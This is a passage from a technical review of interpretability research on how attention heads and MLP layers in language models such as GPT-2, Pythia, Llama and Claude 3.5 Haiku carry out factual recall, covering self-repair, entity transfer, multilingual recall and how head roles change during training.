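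Kamath and colleagues saw signs of compensation in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". They weakened the features for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", but only in their effect on where certain heads attended. The model then stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of heads to get this result, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads.

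The simplest explanation, which the researchers also suspect, is that other heads normally begin to attend to "Sally" when the first ones stop. But they left a fuller investigation for later, and the task was to copy a name rather than recall a fact. Other forms of compensation, such as changes in the MLPs, could also still occur when attention is frozen.

Compensation does not always occur. Niwa and colleagues removed the year's influence on the subject's tokens and found no clear strengthening of the direct route from the year to the final position in any model. Their measure of that route rose by 0.17 to 0.30, but it rose by the same amount when they sent no signal along the route, so the increase came from the removal itself rather than from compensation. With this subtracted, the change was between −0.045 and +0.010. Individual heads may still compensate for one another within a route.

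Self-repair can't have hidden any loss of accuracy on capitals in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, where accuracy fell to zero after the heads were removed. It could partly explain why the Llama models still got 22% to 29% of capitals right, and why the losses for companies were small.

### What a fair test needs

Cutting only a head's direct path to the output measures its direct effect without triggering self-repair, but misses the head's influence through later components. Removing the head in a full run measures its total effect, which includes that influence but mixes it with any self-repair. Researchers therefore need both measurements. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests that other components compensate for the head's removal. The reverse pattern suggests that the head acts mainly through later components.

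Researchers should also choose the heads using different facts from those they test on. This matters most when they try many interventions and keep the best, as Yu and colleagues did. Their final test covered far more prompts than their tuning, but it drew on the same countries and capitals, so it shows only that the effect extends to new combinations of them.

Controls should match the selected heads in number, layer and output size. They should also account for interventions that break the model. In Mazaheri's task with four possible answers, inserting activity from another prompt should produce one particular wrong answer if that activity carries the relevant information. But if the intervention destroys the computation and the model guesses, that answer will also appear a quarter of the time. Using the intact model, which rarely gives that answer, as the baseline produced six false positives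 in one run. Mazaheri instead subtracts the average rate of the other wrong answers, so the expected result is zero when the model is guessing.

Of the recall studies discussed here, Niwa and colleagues come closest to meeting these conditions. They measure the total effect of removing the selected heads, because later heads respond to the loss of the earlier heads' output. If some later heads compensated, more answers depend on the selected heads than the 52% to 67% that changed.

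## What later layers do with what the heads deliver

In Pythia-2.8B, cutting the MLP layers off from the final scores hurts the recall of sports more than cutting off any group of heads. The heads may move only the subject to the final position, where a later MLP layer turns it into the answer. On "The capital of France is", for example, they would move "France" and the MLP layer would turn it into "Paris". Two studies found this sequence in several models, mainly for capital cities. But capitals are also the relation for which heads most clearly write the attribute themselves, so the two processes seem to operate together there.

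### From "Poland" to "Warsaw"

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, gave models one worked example about another country and then asked for the capital of Poland. After each layer, they projected the residual stream at the final position onto the vocabulary. In the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, "Poland" ranked first in layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. They call these stages argument formation and function application, as if the model were computing get_capital(Poland). An MLP layer usually caused the switch, about two thirds of the way through the network. The pattern appeared in four sizes of GPT-2, in GPT-J and in BLOOM (176 billion parameters).

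To find out what the MLP had added, they took its layer 19 output vector from the Poland prompt and replaced the outputs of MLP layers 18 to 23 with it on unrelated prompts. One prompt repeated the words "table mug free China", which leads the model to predict "China" but has nothing to do with capitals. The right capital rose from about 10th place to 3rd on average in the model's predictions and became the top token for 21.3% of countries. Similar vectors put the capitalised form of a word first in 53.5% of cases and the past tense of a verb first in 7.8%.

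For 37% of countries, the vector had no real effect. Sometimes it produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. In GPT-J it worked well for capital letters but only weakly for capital cities. The researchers had to find suitable layers for each model by hand, so they may have missed the right ones in GPT-J.

### What a fixed vector can add

The transplanted vector o is the same for every country. If x is the residual stream it is added to, then, normalisation aside,

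(x + o) U = x U + o U

so o adds the same amount to the score for "Beijing" whether x represents China or Brazil. It can't contain the fact that Beijing is China's capital. Here is an invented example:

| Token | Score before the MLP | Added by the MLP | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Beijing | 6 | +3 | 9 |
| Poland | 3 | −5 | −2 |
| Warsaw | 2 | +3 | 5 |

"China" leads before the update and "Beijing" leads after it, as Merullo and colleagues observed. The MLP has only lowered the scores of countries and raised those of capitals. "Beijing" beats "Warsaw" because it was already ahead when the MLP acted. In the real experiment, the attention layers from 18 on could also have helped, but the later MLPs could not, because the fixed vector had replaced their outputs.

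This makes the transplant result easier to reconcile with the additive account than it first appears. Relation heads and MLPs in Pythia-2.8B also raise the logits of many answers of the right kind without favoring the correct one.

The idea resembles the arithmetic of word2vec, a 2013 method for representing words as vectors, in which "king" is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman". *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) argues that such arithmetic works in language models only within the part of the vector that represents meaning. Much of the rest represents things like spelling, which may be one reason the transplant often failed.

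An MLP's output can depend on the subject, so it can do more than add a fixed vector. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that one MLP layer can turn the sum of a subject vector and a relation vector into the right answer, using three hidden units for every subject-answer pair. That is a lot of units, since 100 subjects and 50 answers would take 15,000. The MLP construction by Nichani and colleagues needs parameters roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

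*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) builds the entity-transfer account into a working model. It fixes the value and output matrices to the identity, so attention passes vectors on unchanged and the MLP has to supply the facts. The model scores above 99% on a measure of whether the facts come from the MLP rather than from attention. However, the design also removes the residual connections, which let heads affect the output scores directly in ordinary models.

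### The same sequence in GPT-2 Small

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for the heads that move information about the country. They used path patching on GPT-2 Small, with prompts that combined 15 countries with 15 phrasings of "the capital of X is". Two heads stood out, L9H8 and L10H0. Both attended mostly to the country, and the more they attended to it, the more their output pointed towards the country's name (correlations of 0.77 and 0.90).

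The country still scored higher than its capital after the attention part of layer 10, and the capital scored higher only after that layer's MLP. Yet when Lv and colleagues projected the MLP's output to the vocabulary, both tokens had essentially no probability. This is possible because which of the two ranks higher depends only on the difference between their scores, and a vector can raise "Paris" relative to "France" while promoting other tokens much more.

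To describe the MLP's contribution, they fitted its output as a weighted sum of the heads' outputs and the incoming residual stream, plus a constant vector. This constant pointed from the country towards the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946 within the plane that contains their unembedding vectors, although about one in ten random directions in a plane would match at least as well. The full MLP output had a similarity of only 0.361. The change in the ranking before and after the MLP is better evidence than either similarity.

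The fitted constant is also the same for every country, so, like the transplanted vector, it can't distinguish Paris from Rome, but L9H8 can. When Lv and colleagues applied L9H8's output-value map to the vector at the country's name, correct capitals appeared among the top five tokens. Some capitals appeared even when the researchers applied the map to the country's raw embedding. L9H8 therefore both moves the country and extracts its capital.

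In Llama-2-7B, the country appeared at layer 19 of 32, and the fitted constants in layers 19 and 22 pointed towards the capital. In OPT-1.3B, on a prompt about England, the constant in layer 20 instead pointed away from "England" and towards "not", a safe way to continue the sentence, and hardly at all towards "London". Lv and colleagues write that "London" became more likely as a by-product of the fall in "England", but the probabilities they print show "London" falling and "England" rising.

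### Telling the two accounts apart on one prompt

One can project the final-position output of a head that attends to the subject to the vocabulary and compare the ranks of the entity and the attribute. The head mainly moves the entity if "France" ranks first, and extracts the attribute if "Paris" does.

A head that ranks "France" first may still rank "Paris" above every other capital, so both ranks are worth checking. The test also works poorly for names with several tokens. Michael Jordan has no single token, so a head could carry his identity to the final position without ranking any recognisable name first.

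A more informative intervention would keep the heads' outputs from the France prompt but replace the later MLP outputs at the final position with those from the same question about Italy. If the model still outputs "Paris", the heads delivered enough to identify the city and the MLPs contributed something general, whereas an output of "Rome" would mean that the MLPs supplied the fact.

For GPT-2 XL, the extraction events already give a partial answer. Attention layers ranked the attribute first on most prompts, so pure entity transfer can't describe what those layers wrote. How often MLPs extracted the answer without earlier help from attention depends on how one reads the overlap figures from Geva and colleagues. Their phrase "17.4% of these examples" literally refers to the prompts with an MLP event (31.3% of the total), but the figures make more sense as shares of all prompts:

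| Prompts with an MLP event | If the figures are shares of all prompts | If they are shares of prompts with an MLP event |
|---|---|---|
| Attention extracted the answer earlier | 17.4% | 5.4% |
| Attention never extracted it | 10.2% | 3.2% |
| Remainder, where the MLP presumably came first | 3.7% | 22.7% |

All entries are converted to shares of all prompts. The literal reading would mean that when both MLPs and attention extracted the answer, MLPs usually did so first, which is hard to believe because attention extracts it much more often. Depending on the reading, an MLP wrote the answer without an earlier attention event on about 14% or 26% of prompts. Entity transfer could occur on more prompts than either figure, because the count would miss an MLP like the one in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, whose output ranks neither the country nor the capital first.

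### Where each account is likely to hold

Whether argument formation occurs seems to depend heavily on the relation. Merullo and colleagues found no sign of it for three relations in which several subjects can share an answer: an animal's category, a person's nationality and a country's language. GPT-2 Medium still got 73% of the nationalities and 71% of the languages right. The language task can be compared directly with the capitals task because both have countries as subjects. The model seems to bring the country's name to the final position for capitals but not for languages.

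Noun plurals are one-to-one but mostly lacked the pattern too, so being one-to-one is not enough. Merullo and colleagues suggest that heads may copy the plain subject when the model can't enrich it first. This would explain why a mechanism found for capitals doesn't appear for athletes, whose names need several layers of processing. But it can't be the whole explanation, because countries are easy to enrich and their names still appear at the final position.

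Products are harder to explain. Lv and colleagues prompted GPT-2 Small for the developers of products such as the iPhone and found that L9H8 was inactive. L10H0 still moved the product's name, but the developer had already emerged at layer 8, so L10H0 can't have supplied the input for deriving it.

The evidence for entity transfer is strongest for capitals in the GPT-2 models and Llama-2-7B, where heads probably deliver both the country and some preference for its capital. Extraction by heads better explains the recall of sports in Pythia-2.8B, and probably most CounterFact prompts in GPT-2 XL.

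Evidence from newer models mostly shows that both attention and MLP layers matter. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) used patching on several models, including Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and found that both were important at the last position from the middle of the network on. This fits either account. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that, in 100 translations from English to Chinese, the MLPs increasingly moved the vector towards the Chinese word from layer 15 on.

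Popovič and Färber found tentative evidence that MLPs combine the subject with the relation. When they passed what each head read from the last subject token through the MLP that follows, the accuracy of probes that identified the relation rose from about 65% to 72–74%. However, they held the MLP's internal gates at their values from the full run. Those values depend on the whole prompt, so the gates could have introduced information about the relation from other tokens.

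### Lowering the answer in the last layer

Later layers can weaken the answer as well as strengthen it. In GPT-2 Small, the capital's probability fell sharply in the last layer. Most heads there attended to the first token and wrote common words such as "and", while the MLP pushed the prediction towards an average of the vocabulary, weighted by how often each word occurs. When Lv and colleagues blocked the heads' attention to the first token and subtracted the MLP's fitted constant, the capital's probability rose from 5.53% to 25.93%.

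They interpret this as protection against confident mistakes. It may also reflect uncertainty about the wording, since "the capital of France is" can continue with "not" or "a" as well as "Paris". In Llama-2-7B, the last layer's heads promoted the answer and only its MLP suppressed it.

### Questions with several right answers

If a model asked for three cities in a country keeps recalling the same one, it has to suppress that city to avoid repeating it. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* studied how Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct list three cities in a country, songs by an artist or films with an actor. It analyzed only lists in which all three answers were correct, which were about 70% of the city lists but only 10% to 15% of the others.

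From the middle layers on, the models' MLPs promoted all three answers at every step, including those already given. From about layer 28 of 32, attention and MLPs suppressed the answers already in the list. For example, after answering "Los Angeles", a model asked for American cities would promote Los Angeles again along with San Francisco and Seattle, then suppress Los Angeles.

The study traces these effects to particular tokens with a method called Token Lens, which takes what all of a layer's heads write from chosen tokens and projects it to the vocabulary. In the middle layers, attention to the subject mainly raised the logits of the subject's own name. It also raised the answers' logits, but much less. This smaller effect appeared especially at layer 25 and was clearer for cities than for songs or films. In the last layers, attention to the subject lowered the logits of its name, and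 attention to earlier answers lowered the logits of those answers.

To test the MLPs, the researchers removed the final position's attention to the subject in every layer and compared the MLP outputs with and without that attention. When the final position could attend to the subject, the MLPs promoted the answers more and, in late layers, suppressed the subject's name. The same test on earlier answers showed that the MLPs used them both to suppress repeats and to promote answers not yet given. Once a list has begun, recall therefore draws on earlier answers as well as the subject.

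When the researchers blocked the final position's attention to itself, the late MLPs promoted the answers more strongly. This looks like self-repair, since late attention to that position normally promotes all three answers, and the next one most.

These results look like entity transfer in newer models, with heads bringing the subject and MLPs supplying the answers. For songs and films, however, the measure may miss much of what the heads deliver because it records only an answer's first token. Both *The Devil Wears Prada* and *The Iron Lady* begin with "The", and a head could carry plenty of information about Meryl Streep's films without promoting that token. The researchers also say they can't tell whether an MLP recalls an answer itself or amplifies one already in the residual stream.

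They also asked whether separate heads handle promotion and suppression. For each prompt, they counted a head as promoting if its score for the subject or any of the three answers was more than one standard deviation above its layer's average, and as suppressing if any of these scores was more than one standard deviation below it. Heads that often promoted also tended to suppress, and the researchers conclude that most heads do both.

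The evidence that the same heads both recall answers and prevent repeats is weak. Most heads had low rates of both, and a head that writes large vectors will cross both thresholds more often whatever its role. The count of suppression also includes cases where a head lowers the score of the subject or of an answer not yet given. A better test would count suppression only for answers already in the list and adjust for the size of each head's output.

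## How the findings vary across models, languages and inputs

The most detailed studies of extraction heads used GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia, mostly on short English prompts that the model answered correctly. Heads in newer models also bring attributes of the subject to the final position. The findings vary more on which components build the subject's vector, whether a prompt in another language activates the right heads, and what those heads do on ordinary text.

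### Early attention in Qwen models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* compares 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Its experiments intervene at the last subject token, so they test how each model builds the subject's vector. The heads that extract the attribute act later, at the final position, and read this vector regardless of which components wrote it. Models that build the vector differently may therefore still extract attributes in the same way.

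In the restoration experiment, the researchers added noise to the subject's embeddings, which makes the right answer less likely. They then restored one component's normal output at one layer and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. Restoring early MLP layers had the largest effect in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, while restoring early attention layers had the largest effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model based on it.

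The severing experiment tests whether the recovery depends on a particular component. The researchers again restored the subject's vector in the noisy run, but kept one attention or MLP layer at its noisy output. They chose the layers where the restoration effects were most concentrated and measured how much of the recovery disappeared:

| Model | Loss after severing attention | Loss after severing the MLP |
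|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 84% |

By this test, MLPs matter far more than attention in all four models, and attention matters least in the two models where restoration had made it look more important. The researchers suggest that information can bypass a severed attention layer. They therefore tried a stronger intervention, setting the output of five consecutive attention or MLP layers to zero at the last subject token. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, zeroing early attention layers greatly reduced the share of subject-related words among the top 50 tokens.

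Two experiments support the claim that early attention matters more than the MLPs, but the third contradicts it. Redundancy could explain the conflict, since a layer may be able to restore an answer that other layers can also supply. The remaining models also make the division between families less clear. In the restoration experiment, both attention and MLPs contributed in the Qwen family as a whole. Llama-3.2-3B depended on early attention when the researchers zeroed layers, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results.

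The difference in early attention effects between the Qwen-based and GPT models probably comes from the base model's design or pretraining. DeepSeek's models mostly resemble the models they are based on, and the one based on Llama 8B relies on early MLPs. The need to combine the tokens of a name probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the Qwen-based models still showed stronger early attention effects than the GPT models on 100 prompts with single-token subjects. The width of the MLPs, the number of heads and the size of the vocabulary don't explain it either.

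Hochman and colleagues found that, on average, the subject had to pass through about five layers in Llama 3.1 8B and seven in Qwen3 8B before the model could answer. The sequence of layers skipped at least one layer for 79% of facts in Qwen and 33% in Llama.

### Relations per head and shared values

Elhelo and Geva tested 20 relations in four categories, including factual and linguistic. Among the heads that implemented at least one relation, 38% in GPT-2 XL covered more than one category, compared with 29% in Phi-2, 20% in each Pythia model and 11% in each Llama-3.1 model. They conclude that each head tends to implement more functions in smaller models, with Llama-3.1 8B as an exception.

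The evidence for an effect of model size is weak. Pythia 12B has the same share as Pythia 6.9B, and Llama-3.1 70B has the same share as the 8B model. The trend appears only between model families, which also differ in their training data, vocabularies and head dimensions.

Elhelo and Geva found that the best heads for a given relation score about equally well in GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and Llama-3.1 70B. This suggests that training tends to produce such heads in many kinds of models. Llama-3.1 8B fits this pattern less well, since its best head for capitals scores only half as high as GPT-2 XL's.

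In the Llama-3.1 models, neighbouring heads often implement the same relation, or one head promotes an answer that another suppresses. These models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory. In Llama-3.1 8B, the groups have four heads. For head h in group g, the output-value matrix is

W_OV^h = W_V^g W_O^h

When the heads in a group attend to "France", they all compress its vector to the same 128 numbers. Depending on how well these numbers identify the country, either all the heads have the information they need to write "Paris" or none do. It would therefore be unsurprising for several heads in a group to learn the same relation.

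The heads still have separate output matrices, so they can turn the same value vector into different tokens. If one head's W_O were the negative of another's, it would suppress exactly what the other promotes. The heads also have separate queries, as *Focusing on Language* (2025) points out. When the prompt asks for a capital, one head could attend to "France" while another attends elsewhere. Scores based only on the output-value weights can't detect this difference in attention.

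Five heads in Llama-3.1 8B pass Elhelo and Geva's threshold for capitals, but they may not be five independent mechanisms, because some of them may use the same value matrix. Heads that share a value matrix read the same information from the subject and use it in different ways.

### English recall heads in other languages

Lu and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B on ten relations in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The model answered 21.3% of the non-English prompts correctly. To see whether the model used the same heads for these prompts as for English ones, the researchers first found the five most important heads for each relation, using English prompts that it answered correctly. The heads that mattered for a book's original language differed from those for an animal's classification.

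They then removed these heads on the non-English prompts. Accuracy fell sharply on prompts the model had answered correctly, while removing the heads had little or no effect on those it had answered incorrectly. Accuracy can't fall on prompts that are already wrong, but the researchers also found that the scores of the correct answer and of the model's own prediction barely changed, so the English heads were contributing little to either.

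To locate the failures, Lu and colleagues projected the vector at the final position to the vocabulary. In 21.7% of the wrong cases, the correct English answer ranked first at layer 21, but the model did not translate it correctly into the prompt's language. In 24% of the cases the model got right, the correct English answer did not rank first at that layer, so either the model doesn't always go through English or the projection sometimes misses the English answer.

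Information about the relation also reached the final position less reliably on non-English prompts. At layer 16, a relation word such as "religion" was the top token there on 43.3% of English prompts and 32.65% of non-English prompts. The model may therefore have a weaker signal of what to extract on non-English prompts. This measure is strict, though, since the relation word ranked first on fewer than half of even the English prompts.

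Five worked examples in the prompt's own language made the English heads active again, and so did adding a single "recall vector" at layer 3. Lu and colleagues made this vector by averaging the final position's vector over prompts with five examples, across all relations and languages, and then doubling it. Removing the English heads then caused a significant drop in performance, which shows that the model had begun to use them. Together with another vector that improved translation into the prompt's language, the recall vector raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average and by 37.6 points in the weakest language, though five worked examples helped more.

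If the researchers added the recall vector only at the final position, as they did with the translation vector, it could not have changed the subject's vector, because earlier positions can't attend to later ones. If so, the information needed for the answer must already have been available in the cases it fixed, and the model had failed to use it. The recall vector is an average over all ten relations, so it doesn't specify one. It may strengthen the part of the query common to all recall prompts, which would make the heads attend more to subjects in general. Lu and colleagues did not test the query separately, so this is only one possible explanation.

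Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, found that several languages often share nearly half of the retrieval heads, which copy information from the prompt, while other retrieval heads are specific to one language. They also identified heads that both retrieve information and map it to the output language. Disabling these heads in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B hurt performance more than disabling the ordinary retrieval heads.

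### How heads change roles during training

Heads in a finished model may have had different roles earlier in training. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed the 1,024 heads of OLMo-7B through 40 training snapshots, using 160 facts from ten relations. For each token the model produced, they traced back from the output and kept the components whose contributions passed a threshold.

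They then sorted the heads by how widely each one contributed. General heads contribute across all tokens in the sentences, and entity heads contribute mainly to the subject and answer tokens. Relation-answer heads contribute to the answers for a particular relation, and answer-specific heads contribute to the answers for particular facts. A head that qualifies for several roles gets the broadest one. These roles describe how widely the model uses a head, not whether the head reads from the subject or the relation.

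| Role | Heads at the first snapshot | Heads late in training | Chance of keeping the role until the next snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 | 95% |
| Entity | 0 | 13 | 45% |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 | 72% |
| Answer-specific | 11 | 99 | 48% |

(The entity counts are the totals minus the counts for the other roles.) The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423, so nearly 60% of heads still had no role in recalling these facts late in training. General heads were the most stable. Many heads joined this group during training, but few left it. Heads in layers 10 to 18 changed roles least, while those in early and late layers changed often.

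The model could recall many facts well before its attention heads settled into these roles. Its accuracy on relations such as a country's capital first reached 80% after about 104 billion training tokens. Accuracy on relations whose answers are people's names, such as the director of a film, first reached 80% after about 293 billion.

The high turnover among answer-specific heads results partly from how the roles are defined. A head counts as a relation-answer head if it contributes to more than 10% of a relation's answers, and since each relation has only 12 to 20 facts, two or three are usually enough. An answer-specific head contributes to only one or two facts, so a small change can give it a new role or none at all. General heads are less sensitive because their role depends on an average over all the facts.

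Hakimi and colleagues also report an overlap of only 0.2 between the answer-specific heads in the final model, trained on about 2.7 trillion tokens, and those in the previous snapshot, taken at 838 billion tokens. The set changed a great deal between the two, but this does not show that it was still changing quickly at the end of training.

Other training studies also found that heads change roles. When Ou and colleagues taught GPT-2 models invented biographies, the proportions of mover, relation and mixed heads levelled off in the later phase. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tracked heads that help a model learn a task from examples. Many of them began as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next, but none turned into induction heads.

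### What the same head does on ordinary text

Studies of factual recall usually name a head after what it does on recall prompts, but the head may do other things on other inputs. Luger and colleagues examined heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku on ordinary text and found that their behavior rarely matched what a narrow task had suggested.

One early-layer head was known for helping the model measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attended between the parts of long words, for example from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability". A third behavior appeared in years such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776". The head attended from "776" to "1".

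These three behaviors accounted for most of the examples the researchers saw. The head's queries, keys and outputs also formed separate clusters for each behavior, so the head probably does not treat all three as the same thing. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed sentence, they found an exact range that the examples had not revealed. The head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits every year up to 1999 in the same way.

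A second head, which earlier work had identified as selecting the correct option in multiple-choice questions, turned out to have a broader function. None of the ordinary texts where its attention was strongest contained such a question. The head seemed to attend to whatever earlier layers had marked as relevant and copy it, for example when the model was about to continue a dialogue between two speakers. The features involved differed from task to task, but the head's key weights mapped them close together. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general function, but they are not fully convinced.

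A sports head in Pythia-2.8B could be like either of these heads. It also promotes words such as "beer" and "gun", which might reflect a separate function or a broad category that includes sport, and recall prompts alone aren't enough to tell which.

Studies that use narrow tasks can also miss heads that do the same thing. Elhelo and Geva used the weights of GPT-2 Small and Medium to study heads that earlier work had linked to copying names or recalling capitals. They found additional functions for all of these heads. They also found 25 more heads in the small model and 46 in the medium one that perform similar operations. Those heads may be inactive on the prompts that the earlier studies used.

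### Whether a single head is the right unit

A head can have several functions in a way that a single MLP neuron can't. When a neuron is active, it adds

a w

to the residual stream, where a is a number and w is a fixed vector. If the neuron responds to both years and line breaks, it writes in the same direction for both, and only the size can differ. Later layers need other neurons to tell which one it was. Spreading information over several neurons in this way is called superposition.

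A head instead adds α x W_OV, a vector whose direction depends on what the head reads. If W_OV has rank at least 2, the head can write in one direction for a year and another for a line break. Later layers can then distinguish the two using this head's output alone. Luger and colleagues therefore point out that a head can have unrelated functions without superposition, although they don't know whether this is true of the line-width head.

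If one head can do several unrelated things, it may be better to study its parts. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) breaks the query, key and value matrices into their main directions, called singular vectors, and uses a language model to describe what each direction responds to. It also finds that a single head can have several interpretations. In one example, a head has high attention scores between holiday-related words such as "pumpkin" and words for seasonal events such as "Halloween".

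A single head could also be too small a unit to analyze. One feature might be spread over several heads that make sense only as a group, which is called attention superposition. As of May 2026, Luger and colleagues suspected that it occurs but knew of no confirmed example in a large language model. Small artificial models can produce forms of it, but it isn't clear that heads in real models work the same way.

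Factual recall involves many heads, but that alone does not make it an example. In the additive account of Chughtai and colleagues, several heads promote "basketball" for Michael Jordan, and one can see this in each head separately. The probes that Popovič and Färber trained were less precise for relations whose evidence was spread over more heads, but this describes how the probes use the heads, not how the model does.

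Sparse decompositions try to solve both problems by replacing a whole attention layer with a large set of simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. Luger and colleagues discuss three methods. Sparse autoencoders decompose the layer's output. Multi-token transcoders keep the model's attention patterns but learn new features to move between positions, while Low-Rank Sparse Attention learns new patterns as well. In all three, each learned feature writes in a single direction, so the methods could separate the unrelated functions of one head and capture as one feature what several heads write together.

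Limiting each feature to a single output direction is a disadvantage for relations with many answers. A head that links countries to capitals has to write "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy, but one such feature can't do both. The decomposition would have to split the relation into many features, perhaps one for each capital, and would no longer show that a single head performs the whole mapping. It would lose much less information for sports, where a head may only need to turn a general basketball direction into the word "basketball".

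Luger and colleagues propose trying these methods first on early-layer heads that people already understand. For the line-width head, a good test would be to build three separate heads, one for each behavior, and check whether their combined output matches the original head's.
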